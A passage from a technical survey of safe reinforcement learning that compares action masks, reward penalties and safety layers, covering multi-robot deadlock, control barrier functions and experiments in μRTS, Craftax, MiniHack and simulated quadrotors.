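- B may not move from cell 3 to cell 2 while A is in the lane ahead of it.

Both robots can reach their goals from every remaining state. A mask can enforce this because "never enter a state from which a goal is unreachable" is a safety property, which a robot breaks at a particular step, here the move out of cell 3.

In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory, a general theory of such rules. Their supervisor can disable some of a system's events but cannot force any event, and the same is true of a mask that always leaves "wait" available. They call a supervisor *non-blocking* if the system can still complete its task from every state it can reach. The repaired mask is non-blocking, and the only additional moves it removes are the two that lead straight into a deadlock.

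Without the rule about who goes first, separate masks that guard against every move the other robot might make would keep both robots out of cell 3 forever, as with the free cell in the previous section.

The repaired mask also requires A to know where B is. If A can see only one cell ahead, it cannot tell from cell 3 whether B is in cell 5. A safe mask then lets A continue only if A remembers passing B or receives a message that the lane is clear. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) cites a 2007 result by Duhaut and colleagues that robots cannot avoid deadlock unless they share some information about the overall situation.

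### Prevention, avoidance and recovery

Designers who want to deal with deadlock have three main strategies. Müller illustrates them with three narrow aisles that robots approach from both ends.

*Prevention* means designing the system so that at least one of the four conditions can never hold. In Müller's example, each aisle has a fixed direction of travel, so robots never meet head-on. This makes routing less flexible, because robots at either end can use only some of the aisles. Robots can also still end up waiting on each other in a circle. If one-way aisles form a loop and every cell of the loop contains a robot, none of them can move under a mask that forbids entering an occupied cell.

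The designers could also break one of the other conditions, though not mutual exclusion, because that would allow collisions. They could break "hold and wait" by making A reserve cells 4 and 5 together before it leaves cell 3. Giving A a reverse gear would break "no preemption", because A could then back out of cell 4 into the bay.

*Avoidance* leaves the layout as it is and controls which agents may go where as the situation changes. In Müller's example, robots can use the aisles in both directions, but a traffic light lets in only one at a time. The repaired mask is also a form of avoidance.

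The best-known avoidance method is the banker's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra designed for allocating a computer's resources. Every job declares in advance the most it may need. Before granting a request, the algorithm checks whether all the jobs could still finish in some order, even if each asked for its declared maximum. If so, the resulting state counts as safe and the algorithm grants the request. Otherwise, the job waits.

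For example, suppose two jobs share three forklifts. Job 1 may need up to two and job 2 may need up to three, and each has one. If job 1 gets the last free forklift, it can finish and return both of its forklifts, and job 2 can then have all three. If job 2 gets it instead, each job may still need one more, and none is free. The algorithm therefore refuses job 2's request. Granting it would lead to an unsafe state but not necessarily a deadlock, because one of the jobs might finish without needing its declared maximum.

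Müller concludes that the algorithm does not carry over directly to robots, which have destinations to reach and obstacles to avoid rather than fixed demands for resources. In the lane, for example, A starts in cell 1 and may need every cell up to 5, where B starts, while B may need every cell down to 1. Neither robot is guaranteed all the cells it may need, so the algorithm classifies the starting state as unsafe. It misses the eight-step solution because it does not account for robots freeing cells behind them as they move, or for one stepping aside into the bay. If the robots started outside the lane, the algorithm would admit only one at a time, like Müller's traffic light.

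This caution keeps the algorithm fast. With n jobs and m types of resource, it needs at most about n² × m comparisons per request. An exact check would also have to consider what jobs can return partway through. That problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The deletion procedure is exact, but it must examine the joint states, whose number grows exponentially with the number of robots.

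*Detection and recovery* means letting deadlocks happen and then resolving them, which usually requires at least one vehicle to abandon its trip and move out of the way. In the lane, neither robot can reverse, so somebody would have to carry one of them out. Recovery can also fail by causing new deadlocks. Müller describes an effect that Jäger and Nebel found in robots without a central controller, where resolving one deadlock creates another, and resolving that one brings back the first.

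Another approach, the "ostrich algorithm", is to ignore deadlocks. Müller notes that this can be cheaper if deadlocks are rare and staff can restart a vehicle by hand, but that an untreated deadlock may spread and bring down the system.

### Livelock and fairness

Even the repaired mask does not ensure that the robots arrive, because both may keep waiting at the start. Making them move whenever they can does not guarantee arrival either. Suppose both robots follow the same policy: move forward if the mask allows it, otherwise move into the bay if possible, and otherwise wait. For a robot in the bay, "forward" means back into cell 3.

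After two steps, A is in cell 3 and B is in cell 4. A cannot move forward, so it enters the bay, while B has to wait because cell 3 was occupied at the start of the step. Both robots then try to enter cell 3, and A goes first, which puts them back where they were two steps earlier. A moves between cell 3 and the bay for ever (a livelock), and B never gets past cell 4 (*starvation*). Both goals remain reachable throughout, because B could enter cell 3 if A stayed in the bay for one extra step.

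A different priority rule solves the problem. If a robot in the lane goes before a robot in the bay, B enters cell 3 at step 4, and the same policy produces the eight-step solution in the table above.

Livelock is common when agents react to one another in the same way. In Müller's example, two storage machines try to reach the same shelf. Each detects the other and retreats, and then both try again at the same moment. Agents that share a policy are prone to this because two agents that observe the same things choose the same action.

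Randomness can break the symmetry. If each of the two machines tries again with probability 0.5, exactly one of them does so in half of all rounds, on average. The chance that the conflict remains after ten rounds is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The machines will almost certainly resolve it eventually, but no fixed number of rounds is guaranteed to be enough.

This is an example of *fairness*, the requirement that an option that keeps being available is eventually taken. With the repaired mask, robots in the lane that choose at random among their allowed actions both reach their goals with probability one, because from every state some sequence of moves takes them there and they have at least some minimum chance of following it each time. With the original mask, the same robots may drive into the deadlock before they arrive and never get out.

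A trained policy usually lacks this randomness. During training, a Q-learning agent occasionally explores, so A will sooner or later wait in the bay at the right moment. If the designers switch exploration off afterwards, A may start going back and forth forever, so they should also test the robots without exploration.

A mask that only blocks collisions therefore does not prevent deadlock. If the mask also keeps every goal reachable, the robots cannot get into a position where they can only wait, provided that the mask's model is correct and it has enough information about all the robots. But no mask that always permits waiting can make the robots reach their goals. That also takes a reward that encourages finishing, a suitable priority rule, or some guarantee of fairness, and a reward helps only as far as the robots have learned from it.

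### Deadlock when robots move continuously

Outside grid worlds, robots choose speeds and directions, and engineers often use *control barrier functions* to keep them apart. A control barrier function gives a number h that is at least zero as long as the system is safe. For two robots at a distance D that must stay at least s apart, it can be

h = D² − s²

The controller allows h to shrink only in proportion to its current value. For a positive constant a, it requires dh/dt ≥ −a · h, so h slows down as it approaches zero and never becomes negative. If two robots are driving straight at each other and share the responsibility equally, each may go no faster than

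a(D² − s²) / (4D)

With s = 1 metre and a = 2 per second, the limit is 0.75 metres per second when the robots are 2 metres apart, about 0.10 when they are 1.1 metres apart, and zero at 1 metre. Each robot drives at the allowed velocity closest to its desired velocity, so this method is a form of action projection.

Grover and colleagues point out that such a controller provably avoids collisions but does not guarantee that the robots reach their goals. Safety is a hard constraint in the calculation, while reaching the goal is only an objective to optimise, as it is for a masked agent that learns from rewards.

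In some situations, deadlock is certain. *Why Does Symmetry Cause Deadlocks?*, by Grover, Liu and Sycara, proves this for two robots that start on the line through their goals and have to get past each other. At first, both drive freely. Then the speed limit restricts one of them, and later both. The distance between them shrinks towards the safety distance, and they stop. The proof holds however far away the goals are and however strongly each robot's controller pulls it towards its own goal. Making one robot more aggressive does not help, because every calculated velocity lies along the same line, so neither robot turns aside.

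Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) show in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* that two deadlocked robots are always exactly at the safety distance, because with any more room they could still move. They also show that the deadlocked states of two robots have measure zero, so a state picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. Their two wheeled robots deadlocked only when perfectly aligned at the start, which was so difficult to arrange that the researchers began the experiment with the robots already deadlocked. However, their 2022 paper reports a physical experiment in which three robots deadlocked and somebody had to free them.

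Deadlock between two such robots should therefore be rare on an open floor. It is more likely in a narrow lane, where the walls keep the robots aligned and leave no room to turn aside. Crowding also makes matters worse. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, observe that as the density of robots increases, a team with a separate collision-avoidance controller spends more of its time avoiding collisions and less on its task.

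More robots can also deadlock in many more ways. Grover and colleagues count the patterns of which robots are blocking which in a deadlock, and find 1 for two robots, 4 for three and 18 for four. For N ≥ 3 robots, they give a lower bound of (N + 1) · (N − 1)! / 2 patterns, or about 2 million for ten robots.

The simplest remedy is to push the robots a little to one side once they have stopped. However, Grover and colleagues warn that a push may cause a collision, and that the same controller may bring the robots back into deadlock. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, instead combine deadlock detection with consistent pushes modelled on traffic rules. The pushes must be consistent because two robots facing each other get past if both turn to their own left, but still block each other if one turns left and the other right.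 In this design, a robot brakes when no other command satisfies all its constraints. Braking ensures that there is always a safe action, but it can leave the robots stopped for good, so the design also needs the pushes.

The 2019 paper by Grover and colleagues describes a remedy for deadlock and proves that it works. Robots that have stopped short of their goals circle each other at exactly the safety distance until they have swapped sides, and then drive on. The distance between them does not shrink after that, so they cannot deadlock again. The proof assumes that the goals are further apart than the safety distance and that the robots' controllers do not overshoot. The method covers two or three robots, and they need room to circle.

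Other methods act before the robots stop. The controller in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) calculates a deadlock indicator and turns on its countermeasures only when needed. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) deals with doorways and similar bottlenecks by measuring the angle between two robots' relative position and relative velocity. An angle near zero indicates a symmetric situation in which both robots are about to reach the bottleneck at the same time.

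The method then changes the robots' speeds but not their paths, so that one clears the bottleneck before the other gets there. Suppose two robots are each 4 metres from a passage that is 4 metres long, and both drive at 1 metre per second. The second robot will reach the passage in 4 seconds. The first must have covered 8 metres by then, so it must drive at 2 metres per second. *LIVEPOINT* (2025), which uses the same approach, likewise requires a speed factor of at least 2 for its guarantee. In the lane with the passing bay, changing speed could decide which robot reaches the bay first, but it could not free two robots already face to face.

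## Experiments: masks and penalties for invalid actions

The cleanest comparisons of masks and penalties come from experiments on invalid actions. An invalid action wastes a step but harms nobody, so researchers can let agents make millions of these mistakes and count them.

### A resource-gathering game

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón compared masks and penalties as the number of invalid actions grows, using μRTS, a simplified strategy game. A worker earns 1 point for picking up a resource and another for bringing it to its base, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. At each step, the agent first picks a map cell, and its command goes to the unit there. The base and the worker are usually the only units it can command, so a random pick is valid with probability 2/16 (12.5%) on a 4 × 4 map and 2/576 (about 0.35%) on a 24 × 24 map.

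The agents trained for 500,000 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method. Some agents had a mask, and others lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The table shows the average return in the last ten games over four runs with different random seeds.

| Map | Mask | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask removed after training |
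|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 17.37 |

The penalties mostly stopped the invalid actions. Agents trained without a penalty on the largest map gave about 198 of their 200 commands to empty cells. Adding a penalty almost eliminated such commands in every setting except the largest penalty on the largest map, where they averaged 50 per game. One failed run out of four would produce that average. But most of the penalised agents also stopped earning points. On the smallest map, agents facing a penalty of 1 never picked an invalid unit and never collected anything. An agent can get this result by selecting its own worker and telling it to do nothing.

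An untrained agent on the smallest map picks an invalid unit in about 175 of 200 steps. With a penalty of 1, it loses about 175 points per game, far more than it could earn by gathering. With a penalty of 0.01, it loses about 1.75 points, a little less than the 2 points it gets for delivering one load. *VAM* (2026), a study of action masking in chess, points out that an infinite penalty makes the best policy the same as under a hard mask. In these experiments, however, larger penalties moved the trained agents away from that policy, because the agents learned to do nothing before they had learned which actions were worth taking.

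Difficulty in finding the first reward does not fully explain why penalised agents failed. On the 10 × 10 map, they earned their first point within about 17,000 steps, compared with about 250 for masked agents, but still did not learn to gather in the more than 480,000 steps that remained.

The mask was partial, so the masked agents still had to learn by trial which directions and command types worked. The comparison therefore shows how much it helps to mask only the two largest parts of a command. It covers one simple task and a short training run, and longer experiments have since found a much smaller gap.

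### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask from agents trained with it and tested them again. On the largest map, these agents gave about 150 commands per game to empty cells, and their return fell from 40 to about 17. They still did far better than any penalised agent on the three larger maps, but the best penalised agents beat them on the smallest map.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points to one reason for this dependence. Training lowers the logit of a poor valid action but leaves the logit of a masked invalid action unchanged. Suppose training has raised a good action's logit to 2 and lowered a poor valid one's to −2, while an invalid one's stays at 0. Without the mask, the agent picks the invalid action with probability 0.12 and the poor valid one with probability 0.02.

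The number of masked actions also matters. On the 24 × 24 map, 574 cells are normally masked. Without the mask, if those cells' logits stay at 0, the two valid cells need logits of about 5.7 to receive half the total probability. On the 4 × 4 map, with 14 masked cells, they need only about 1.9. Masked training does not create this gap, because the mask already gives the valid cells all the probability.

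Another test used the faulty implementation described earlier, in which the agent samples from the masked probabilities but computes its updates from the unmasked ones. These agents earned 59.6 points on the smallest map, 40 on the two middle maps and 38.5 on the largest. On the smallest map, they learned to cross to the other side for more resources. On the largest, they needed 49% of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for correctly masked agents, and their policies changed much more sharply between updates. The error did not prevent learning in this game, but Huang and Ontañón expect it to cause problems in harder ones.

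### Why agents stop trying actions they will need later

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with training without a mask. Suppose the parcel robot's "unload" action works only at a loading dock at the end of a long aisle. Each time the robot tries to unload in the aisle, it wastes a step, so the algorithm lowers the logit of "unload" there. The same network weights determine that logit at the dock, so the robot becomes less likely to unload there even before it first reaches the dock.

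To analyse this, they write the logit of action a in state s as φ(s) · w_a. Here φ(s) is a list of features that the network computes from the state, and w_a is a list of weights for the action. On average, one update changes the logit in an unvisited state s* by

−η · φ(s*) · (average over visited states s of π(a | s) · |A(s, a)| · φ(s))

η is the step size, and A(s, a) is the advantage, which is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in state s. The advantage is negative for an invalid action.

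If the aisle has features (1, 0) and the dock (0.8, 0.6), the product of the two lists is 0.8, so the logit at the dock falls by 80% as much as the logit in the aisle. Ten updates that each take 0.5 off the aisle logit take 4 off the dock logit. The theorem states that if the updates have lowered the logit in s* by a total of K, and all n actions started out equally likely, then

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

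For the robot, the probability of unloading at the dock falls from 0.25 to at most 0.0046. Dividing by n is valid because the changes to the logits in a state sum to zero, so the softmax denominator, which is the sum of the logits' exponentials, never drops below its starting value of n.

The theorem has two main conditions:

- In every visited state, the action is invalid and worse than the best valid action by some margin.
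- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, so that the product in the formula is positive.

It also assumes that the features stay fixed during training, but in a neural network they change along with the policy. Zabounidis and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The first condition does not require a penalty, since a wasted step already makes the action worse. A penalty makes the advantage more negative, which speeds up the suppression by the same formula. This fits the poor results of the largest penalties in μRTS, although Huang and Ontañón did not measure suppression.

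In the journal version, Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay as exponential in the number of updates. In the formula above, the decay is exponential only while the updates stay the same size. Each update is proportional to π(a | s) in the visited states, so when the robot tries to unload in the aisle a tenth as often, each update has roughly a tenth of the effect.

Many designers add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random, to stop the probability of any action from falling close to zero. The journal version calls this remedy "reactive rather than preventive". The bonus produces no direct update in unvisited states, and it counteracts the suppression of an action only after the agent reaches a state, when the action's probability there is already small.

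### Tests in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in two games. Craftax is a survival game with nine floors and 43 actions, of which only five to eight are usually valid at once. "Descend" is valid only when the agent is on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on that floor. In the MiniHack task, the agent has 11 actions and must open doors to get through five rooms.

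Without a mask, the agent's probability of descending when it could fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million steps. The probability of opening a door when next to one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

The table shows the final returns of three kinds of network in Craftax after a billion steps, averaged over four seeds. The last two columns are for agents that also learned to predict which actions are valid.

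| Network | No mask | Mask | Mask and classifier, supplied mask in test | Mask and classifier, predicted mask in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Transformer hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Over long training runs, masking mainly saved time. In Craftax, masked agents finished 4–13% ahead of unmasked ones, a much smaller lead than in μRTS. Unmasked agents can recover once they have visited ladders often enough to relearn the value of "descend". In a smaller version of Craftax with 17 actions, masked and unmasked agents finished within about 3% of each other. They also finished level in MiniHack, but the hybrid network needed 84% of its training to reach the maximum return without a mask and 63% with one.

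Craftax does not penalise invalid actions, so its results compare masking with no intervention. They support the account of suppression but give no evidence about how large a penalty should be. MiniHack's default penalty was 0.01 for an invalid action that did not use up a turn.

### Learning to predict the mask

Agents trained only with a mask performed badly without it. In Craftax their return fell to −0.9, the score of an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing. In MiniHack it fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3. This is a steeper fall than in μRTS, but the tests may differ, because an appendix to the preprint attributes the Craftax collapse to the lack of a trained classifier.

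The masked agents' features were highly correlated (0.8 or more) between states where an action was valid and states where it was not. The mask already excluded invalid actions during training, so the network did not need to learn to distinguish these states.

To correct this, Zabounidis and colleagues add a feasibility classifier. For each action, an extra network output uses the same features as the policy to estimate the probability that the action is valid. During training, the true mask still restricts the agent's choices and also supplies the classifier's labels. After training, the agent can build its own mask by blocking every action with an estimate below 0.5. With the classifier, the correlation between valid and invalid states fell to about 0.4.

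Wrongly blocking an action that the policy would take 90% of the time changes its behaviour far more than blocking one it would almost never take, so the method gives more weight to classifier errors that would change the policy more. Under its predicted mask, the hybrid network earned 43.2 with this weighting and 21.2 with a standard loss that concentrates on hard cases but ignores their effect on the policy.

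*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives a related argument for learning validity separately from reward. Whether a rule permits an action is often certain, while the reward that follows may be random. A penalty combines the two into one number, so the agent has to average over many attempts to learn what it could have learned from a single rejection. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels learns validity separately from reward.

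The preprint reports that working without a supplied mask lowers performance by 2%, but this compares the classifier agent's 43.2 with the 43.9 of the agent that never had a mask. The classifier agent earns 48.8 with the supplied mask, so removing the mask lowers its result by about 11%. The journal version states that the classifier also improves on masking alone, but in the preprint's Craftax results, only the hybrid network did better with the classifier. The other two networks did slightly worse.

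Another test added the classifier to an agent trained without a mask. With predicted masks, this agent did as well as the one trained with both a mask and the classifier. A mask that is available only during training therefore speeds up early learning but may not lead to a better final policy.

### What a masked policy pays attention to

In 2026, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues studied the same question by examining the inputs that a policy uses. *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* simulates vehicles on a 20-kilometre highway that send computing tasks to servers at roadside base stations. For each request, the agent chooses a server or drops the task. A choice is infeasible if the server lacks enough processor, memory or disk capacity, or if a task that is due to move would stay on the same server.

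One agent had a mask, and the other received a fixed penalty for an infeasible choice, which left the network unchanged. Everything else was the same, including the algorithm (PPO), the size of the network and the rewards for feasible choices. Each version ran with five random seeds.

The masked agent levelled off after about 500,000 steps at a reward of around 280. The penalised agent levelled off after about 900,000 steps at 240–250, including the penalties it was still receiving. Its share of infeasible choices peaked near 65% and fell to about 3%.

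Sayegh and colleagues then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. They divided the inputs into those that determine whether a choice is feasible, such as free capacity, and those that affect only how good it is, such as the vehicle's speed. Feasibility inputs accounted for 59.7% of the total contribution in the penalised agent and 51.9% in the masked one. The difference is modest, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points, and it depends on how the inputs were sorted. A server's load, for example, was classed as a quality input, although it is also related to capacity. The researchers suggest repeating the analysis with other groupings.

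The researchers also tested the agents outside their training conditions. In one test, they spread the same total capacity over more servers, so each filled up sooner. The masked agent accepted slightly more tasks than the penalised agent with up to six servers, but with seven or more its acceptance rate dropped sharply and the penalised agent did better. Adding vehicles beyond the training range had a similar effect.

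A mask left on still rules out infeasible choices in these conditions, but it does not indicate which feasible server to keep free for later requests. An agent that has learned to monitor capacity may make that choice better. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because the two agents differed in their whole training experience, not only in how much they relied on capacity. The result also comes from a single simulated network.

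### Masks that carry human judgement

The masks in the experiments above come from the rules of the environment. Designers can also use a mask to impose an expert's advice by blocking actions that the rules allow but the expert considers unwise. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tests this in three business problems.

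The first is a car factory's paint shop, where every change of colour takes time. Unpainted cars wait in parallel lanes, and the agent decides where to store the next car and which one to release. The unmasked agent lost 10 points for each invalid move and gained 1 for each release that needed no colour change. One mask blocked invalid moves. Two others enforced provably optimal moves, such as releasing a car whose colour matches the one in use. A fourth enforced the rule of thumb that a car should wait behind another of the same colour.

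The agent with all four masks caused about half as many colour changes as the unmasked one when there were eight lanes of eight places, but the masks made almost no difference with two lanes of two places. The masks also sped up learning. In a medium-sized example, the unmasked agent needed 500,000 steps before its rewards became positive, while an agent with only the mask against invalid moves earned positive rewards from the first episode.

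In the second problem, a company must keep its electricity use below a limit all day. It may switch off the air conditioning up to three times a day, for 15 minutes each time. The agent learns only at the end of the day whether it succeeded. An untrained agent that switches it off half the time uses up all three switch-offs in about 90 minutes on average, usually long before the peak. Unmasked agents never solved the problem in 100 test days, even with perfect forecasts.

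The mask allowed switching off only when forecast demand was above a threshold. With thresholds of 0.6 or lower, agents failed every day, just as they did without a mask. At 1.2, they succeeded on every day with perfect forecasts and on 34% of days with the least accurate forecasts. This threshold was close to the company's limit of 1.24, so the mask gave agents much of the solution. To choose it, the designers had to know roughly which hours would be difficult.

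The third problem shows how expert advice can hurt performance. A shop orders goods that take several periods to arrive. It pays 1 per period for each item left in stock and 1 or 4 for each sale it loses. Both masks use the base-stock rule, which orders enough to bring current stock plus incoming orders up to a fixed level. One mask allows only orders within 10 items of the rule's suggestion, and the other allows only orders at least as large as the suggestion. The table shows the average cost per period.

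| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

Both masks lowered the shop's costs by 2.5–5% when a lost sale cost 4, but raised them by up to 16% when it cost 1. The base-stock rule approaches the best policy as lost sales become very expensive, but when they are cheap, the shop can do better by ordering less.

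For a lost-sale cost of 1, the researchers set the stock level at 18. If the shop has 5 items and nothing on order, the rule suggests ordering 13. Orders come in multiples of 10, so the first mask allows 10 or 20, and the second allows only 20 or more. Neither mask lets the agent order nothing for a period, even if it has learned that waiting is cheaper.

A reward for following the rule would have left that option open. But Stappert and colleagues note that an agent may never discover a rewarded action, and that a bonus for one step may not change which plan is best overall. They suggest combining the two methods or adjusting the mask as the agent learns, but tested neither idea.

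### From wasted steps to harm

A penalty that looks successful in these experiments could be unacceptable where mistakes cause harm. In the vehicle network, the penalised agent still made infeasible choices about 3% of the time after training. Its error rate was never lower during training, so it made at least 45,000 infeasible choices over 1.5 million training steps. Comparing masks and penalties for unsafe actions requires counting such mistakes, including those made during training, and learning curves do not show them.

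Masks may also speed up learning less when they remove unsafe actions instead of invalid ones. On the largest μRTS map, the mask removed more than 99% of the cells the agent could pick. Masking one unsafe move out of three saves a warehouse robot much less exploration. Similarly, the mask helped more in the version of Craftax where a smaller share of actions was valid, though the two versions differ in other ways too. Designers mask unsafe actions mainly to prevent harm, so they may reasonably accept a loss of performance like the 16% in the inventory problem if the mask prevents injuries.

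Suppression can affect safety even when every action is valid, because the derivation applies to any action that is worse than the alternatives in every visited state. An emergency stop is such an action during ordinary driving, so by its first emergency an agent could have become very unlikely to use it. A mask against invalid actions would not help, because stopping is always valid. A safety mask would help if it removed every other action when only stopping was safe. The spread of updates between states can also be useful. For example, a robot penalised for driving into one stairwell may avoid a similar one it has never seen.

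The dependence of trained policies on their masks is more serious when the mask prevents harm. In the Snake experiments described at the start, agents trained with a shield were often less safe once it was removed. A learned classifier is a weak replacement for the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues report 99% accuracy, but with 43 actions and independent errors, about 35% of states would have at least one wrong label. Most of those errors would be harmless, such as allowing the agent to craft a tool without materials. But the Craftax mask also blocks steps into lava, where a wrong label can kill the agent. The classifier uses a threshold of 0.5 for both kinds of action. A designer could set a much higher threshold for dangerous actions, although this would sometimes block safe moves.

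## Experiments: keeping simulated machines out of danger

In simulations of physical machines, researchers can count crashes instead of wasted steps. Most of these machines have continuous actions, such as a velocity or a thrust, so a mask cannot check every possible value individually. Many designs therefore let the agent propose any action, then correct it before execution if it is unsafe.

### A safety layer and shaped rewards

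In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran an early comparison of this approach with reward penalties. In two of their four tasks, the agent keeps a ball close to a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. It sets the ball's velocity, along a line in one task and inside a cube in the other. In the other two tasks, it steers a spaceship to a fixed target by firing thrusters, either in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends if the ball leaves its region or the ship's bow touches a wall.

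Before reinforcement learning starts, the agent acts at random for 1,000 episodes in each task. From these episodes, a small neural network learns how actions change a safety signal, such as the ball's position:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(s) · a

Here g(s) is the network's output, which gives the effect of each part of the action in state s. During reinforcement learning, a "safety layer" uses this prediction to make the smallest change that keeps the signal within its limit:

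corrected a = a − (excess / (g · g)) · g

The excess is how far the predicted signal would pass the limit, or zero if it would not. Suppose the ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball by 0.1 before the next decision. A proposed velocity of 1.2 would take the ball to 0.97, an excess of 0.07. The layer subtracts (0.07 / 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.7, and the remaining velocity of 0.5 takes the ball to 0.9.

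The learning algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), whose policy network outputs a single action instead of probabilities. To test penalties, Dalal and colleagues gave the agent a negative reward whenever it came within a set margin of a boundary. The penalty was 1 in the ball tasks and 1,000 in the spaceship tasks, on the same scale as the rewards for success. They tried six margins from 0.08 to 0.23 and used the best for each task. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

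| Task | DDPG alone | Best shaped reward | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a line | Reasonable return, most violations | Better return, fewer violations | Highest return, no violations |
| Ball in a cube | Reasonable return only in the best runs, most violations | Better return, fewer violations | Highest return, no violations |
| Spaceship, both tasks | No useful policy, many violations | Highly negative return, many violations | Quickly learned a good policy, no violations |

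With every margin, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation, and the best margin varied between tasks without a clear pattern. But Dalal and colleagues did not vary the size of the penalty, so a better-tuned one might have worked better. In the spaceship tasks, reaching the target earned 1,000 points once, while each step near a wall subtracted 1,000, so two such steps outweighed the reward for reaching the target.

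The safety layer also made learning faster, partly because the tasks restarted after a crash. An unprotected ship usually hit a wall before it found the target, while a ship with the layer could keep exploring until it got there.

Soft methods have had similar trouble in newer tests, such as the HASARD cave task described at the start.

### What the zero violations depended on

The safety layer had no violations in any of the four tasks with any of the ten seeds. These experiments do not prove that it will always prevent violations. Krasowski and colleagues list the method among those with probabilistic guarantees because it relies on a model learned from data.

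That model predicts only one step ahead, so a check based on it can fail when a machine needs several steps to brake, as with the car that had to stop before position 10. Dalal and colleagues therefore started the corrections early. The layer kept the ball 0.1 away from the real boundary and the ship 0.05 away from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. Whether such a margin is enough depends on the machine's speed and how quickly it can slow down. For example, a ship that can slow down by 0.1 units per second squared stops within 0.05 units only if its speed is at most 0.1 units per second.

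The correction formula also assumes that a safe action exists and that no more than one constraint requires a correction at a time. The second assumption suits an open space where one wall is clearly the nearest. If a robot approaches two walls at once, correcting for one may push it towards the other. Corners caused no problems in the four tasks. Designers can also merge two constraints by using the distance to whichever wall is closer, but Dalal and colleagues tried merging only in their simplest task and left larger combinations to future work.

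The quality of the random data also mattered. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the safety signal more accurately, but the resulting safety layer worked worse. Dalal and colleagues attribute the worse performance to less exploratory data.

The count of zero excludes the 1,000 random episodes, some of which could end in violations. For a real plant, such as a cooling system, Dalal and colleagues assume that a cautious backup controller takes over when the system reaches a conservative limit. Without such a backup, an engineer would need another safe way to collect the first data. The published violation counts come from evaluation episodes, one run after each training episode.

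### Replacement, projection and masking

In their benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues gave all the methods the same verified set of safe states. One task is to keep a pendulum upright. The other is to make a quadrotor hover at a given point despite random gusts of limited strength, which the verified set takes into account. The quadrotor flies in a vertical plane, and its state has six numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt and one for the rate of tilting.

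The researchers used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. PPO ran in two versions, one with discrete and one with continuous actions. DQN (a deep Q-learning method) used discrete actions. TD3 and SAC, which can learn from past data, used continuous ones.

None of the protected agents left the safe set, as expected from the induction proof. The unprotected agents broke constraints during training, even after their rewards had levelled off. In quadrotor tests after training, among the unprotected agents, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while discrete PPO had no violations. So an unprotected agent can learn to act safely, but its designers can only find out by testing it.

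The quadrotor's reward depended on how close it was to the hovering point and how large its actions were, with no separate penalty for leaving the safe set. The benchmark therefore compares different kinds of hard protection with each other and with no protection, but it does not show how well a penalty would have worked.

The table shows the quadrotor's average reward over 30 test episodes, where values closer to zero are better. Percentages give the share of steps in which the safeguard changed the action. Replacement here uses a random safe action, and the penalty subtracts a constant from the reward each time the safeguard changes an action during training.

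| Method | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Replacement and penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Projection and penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

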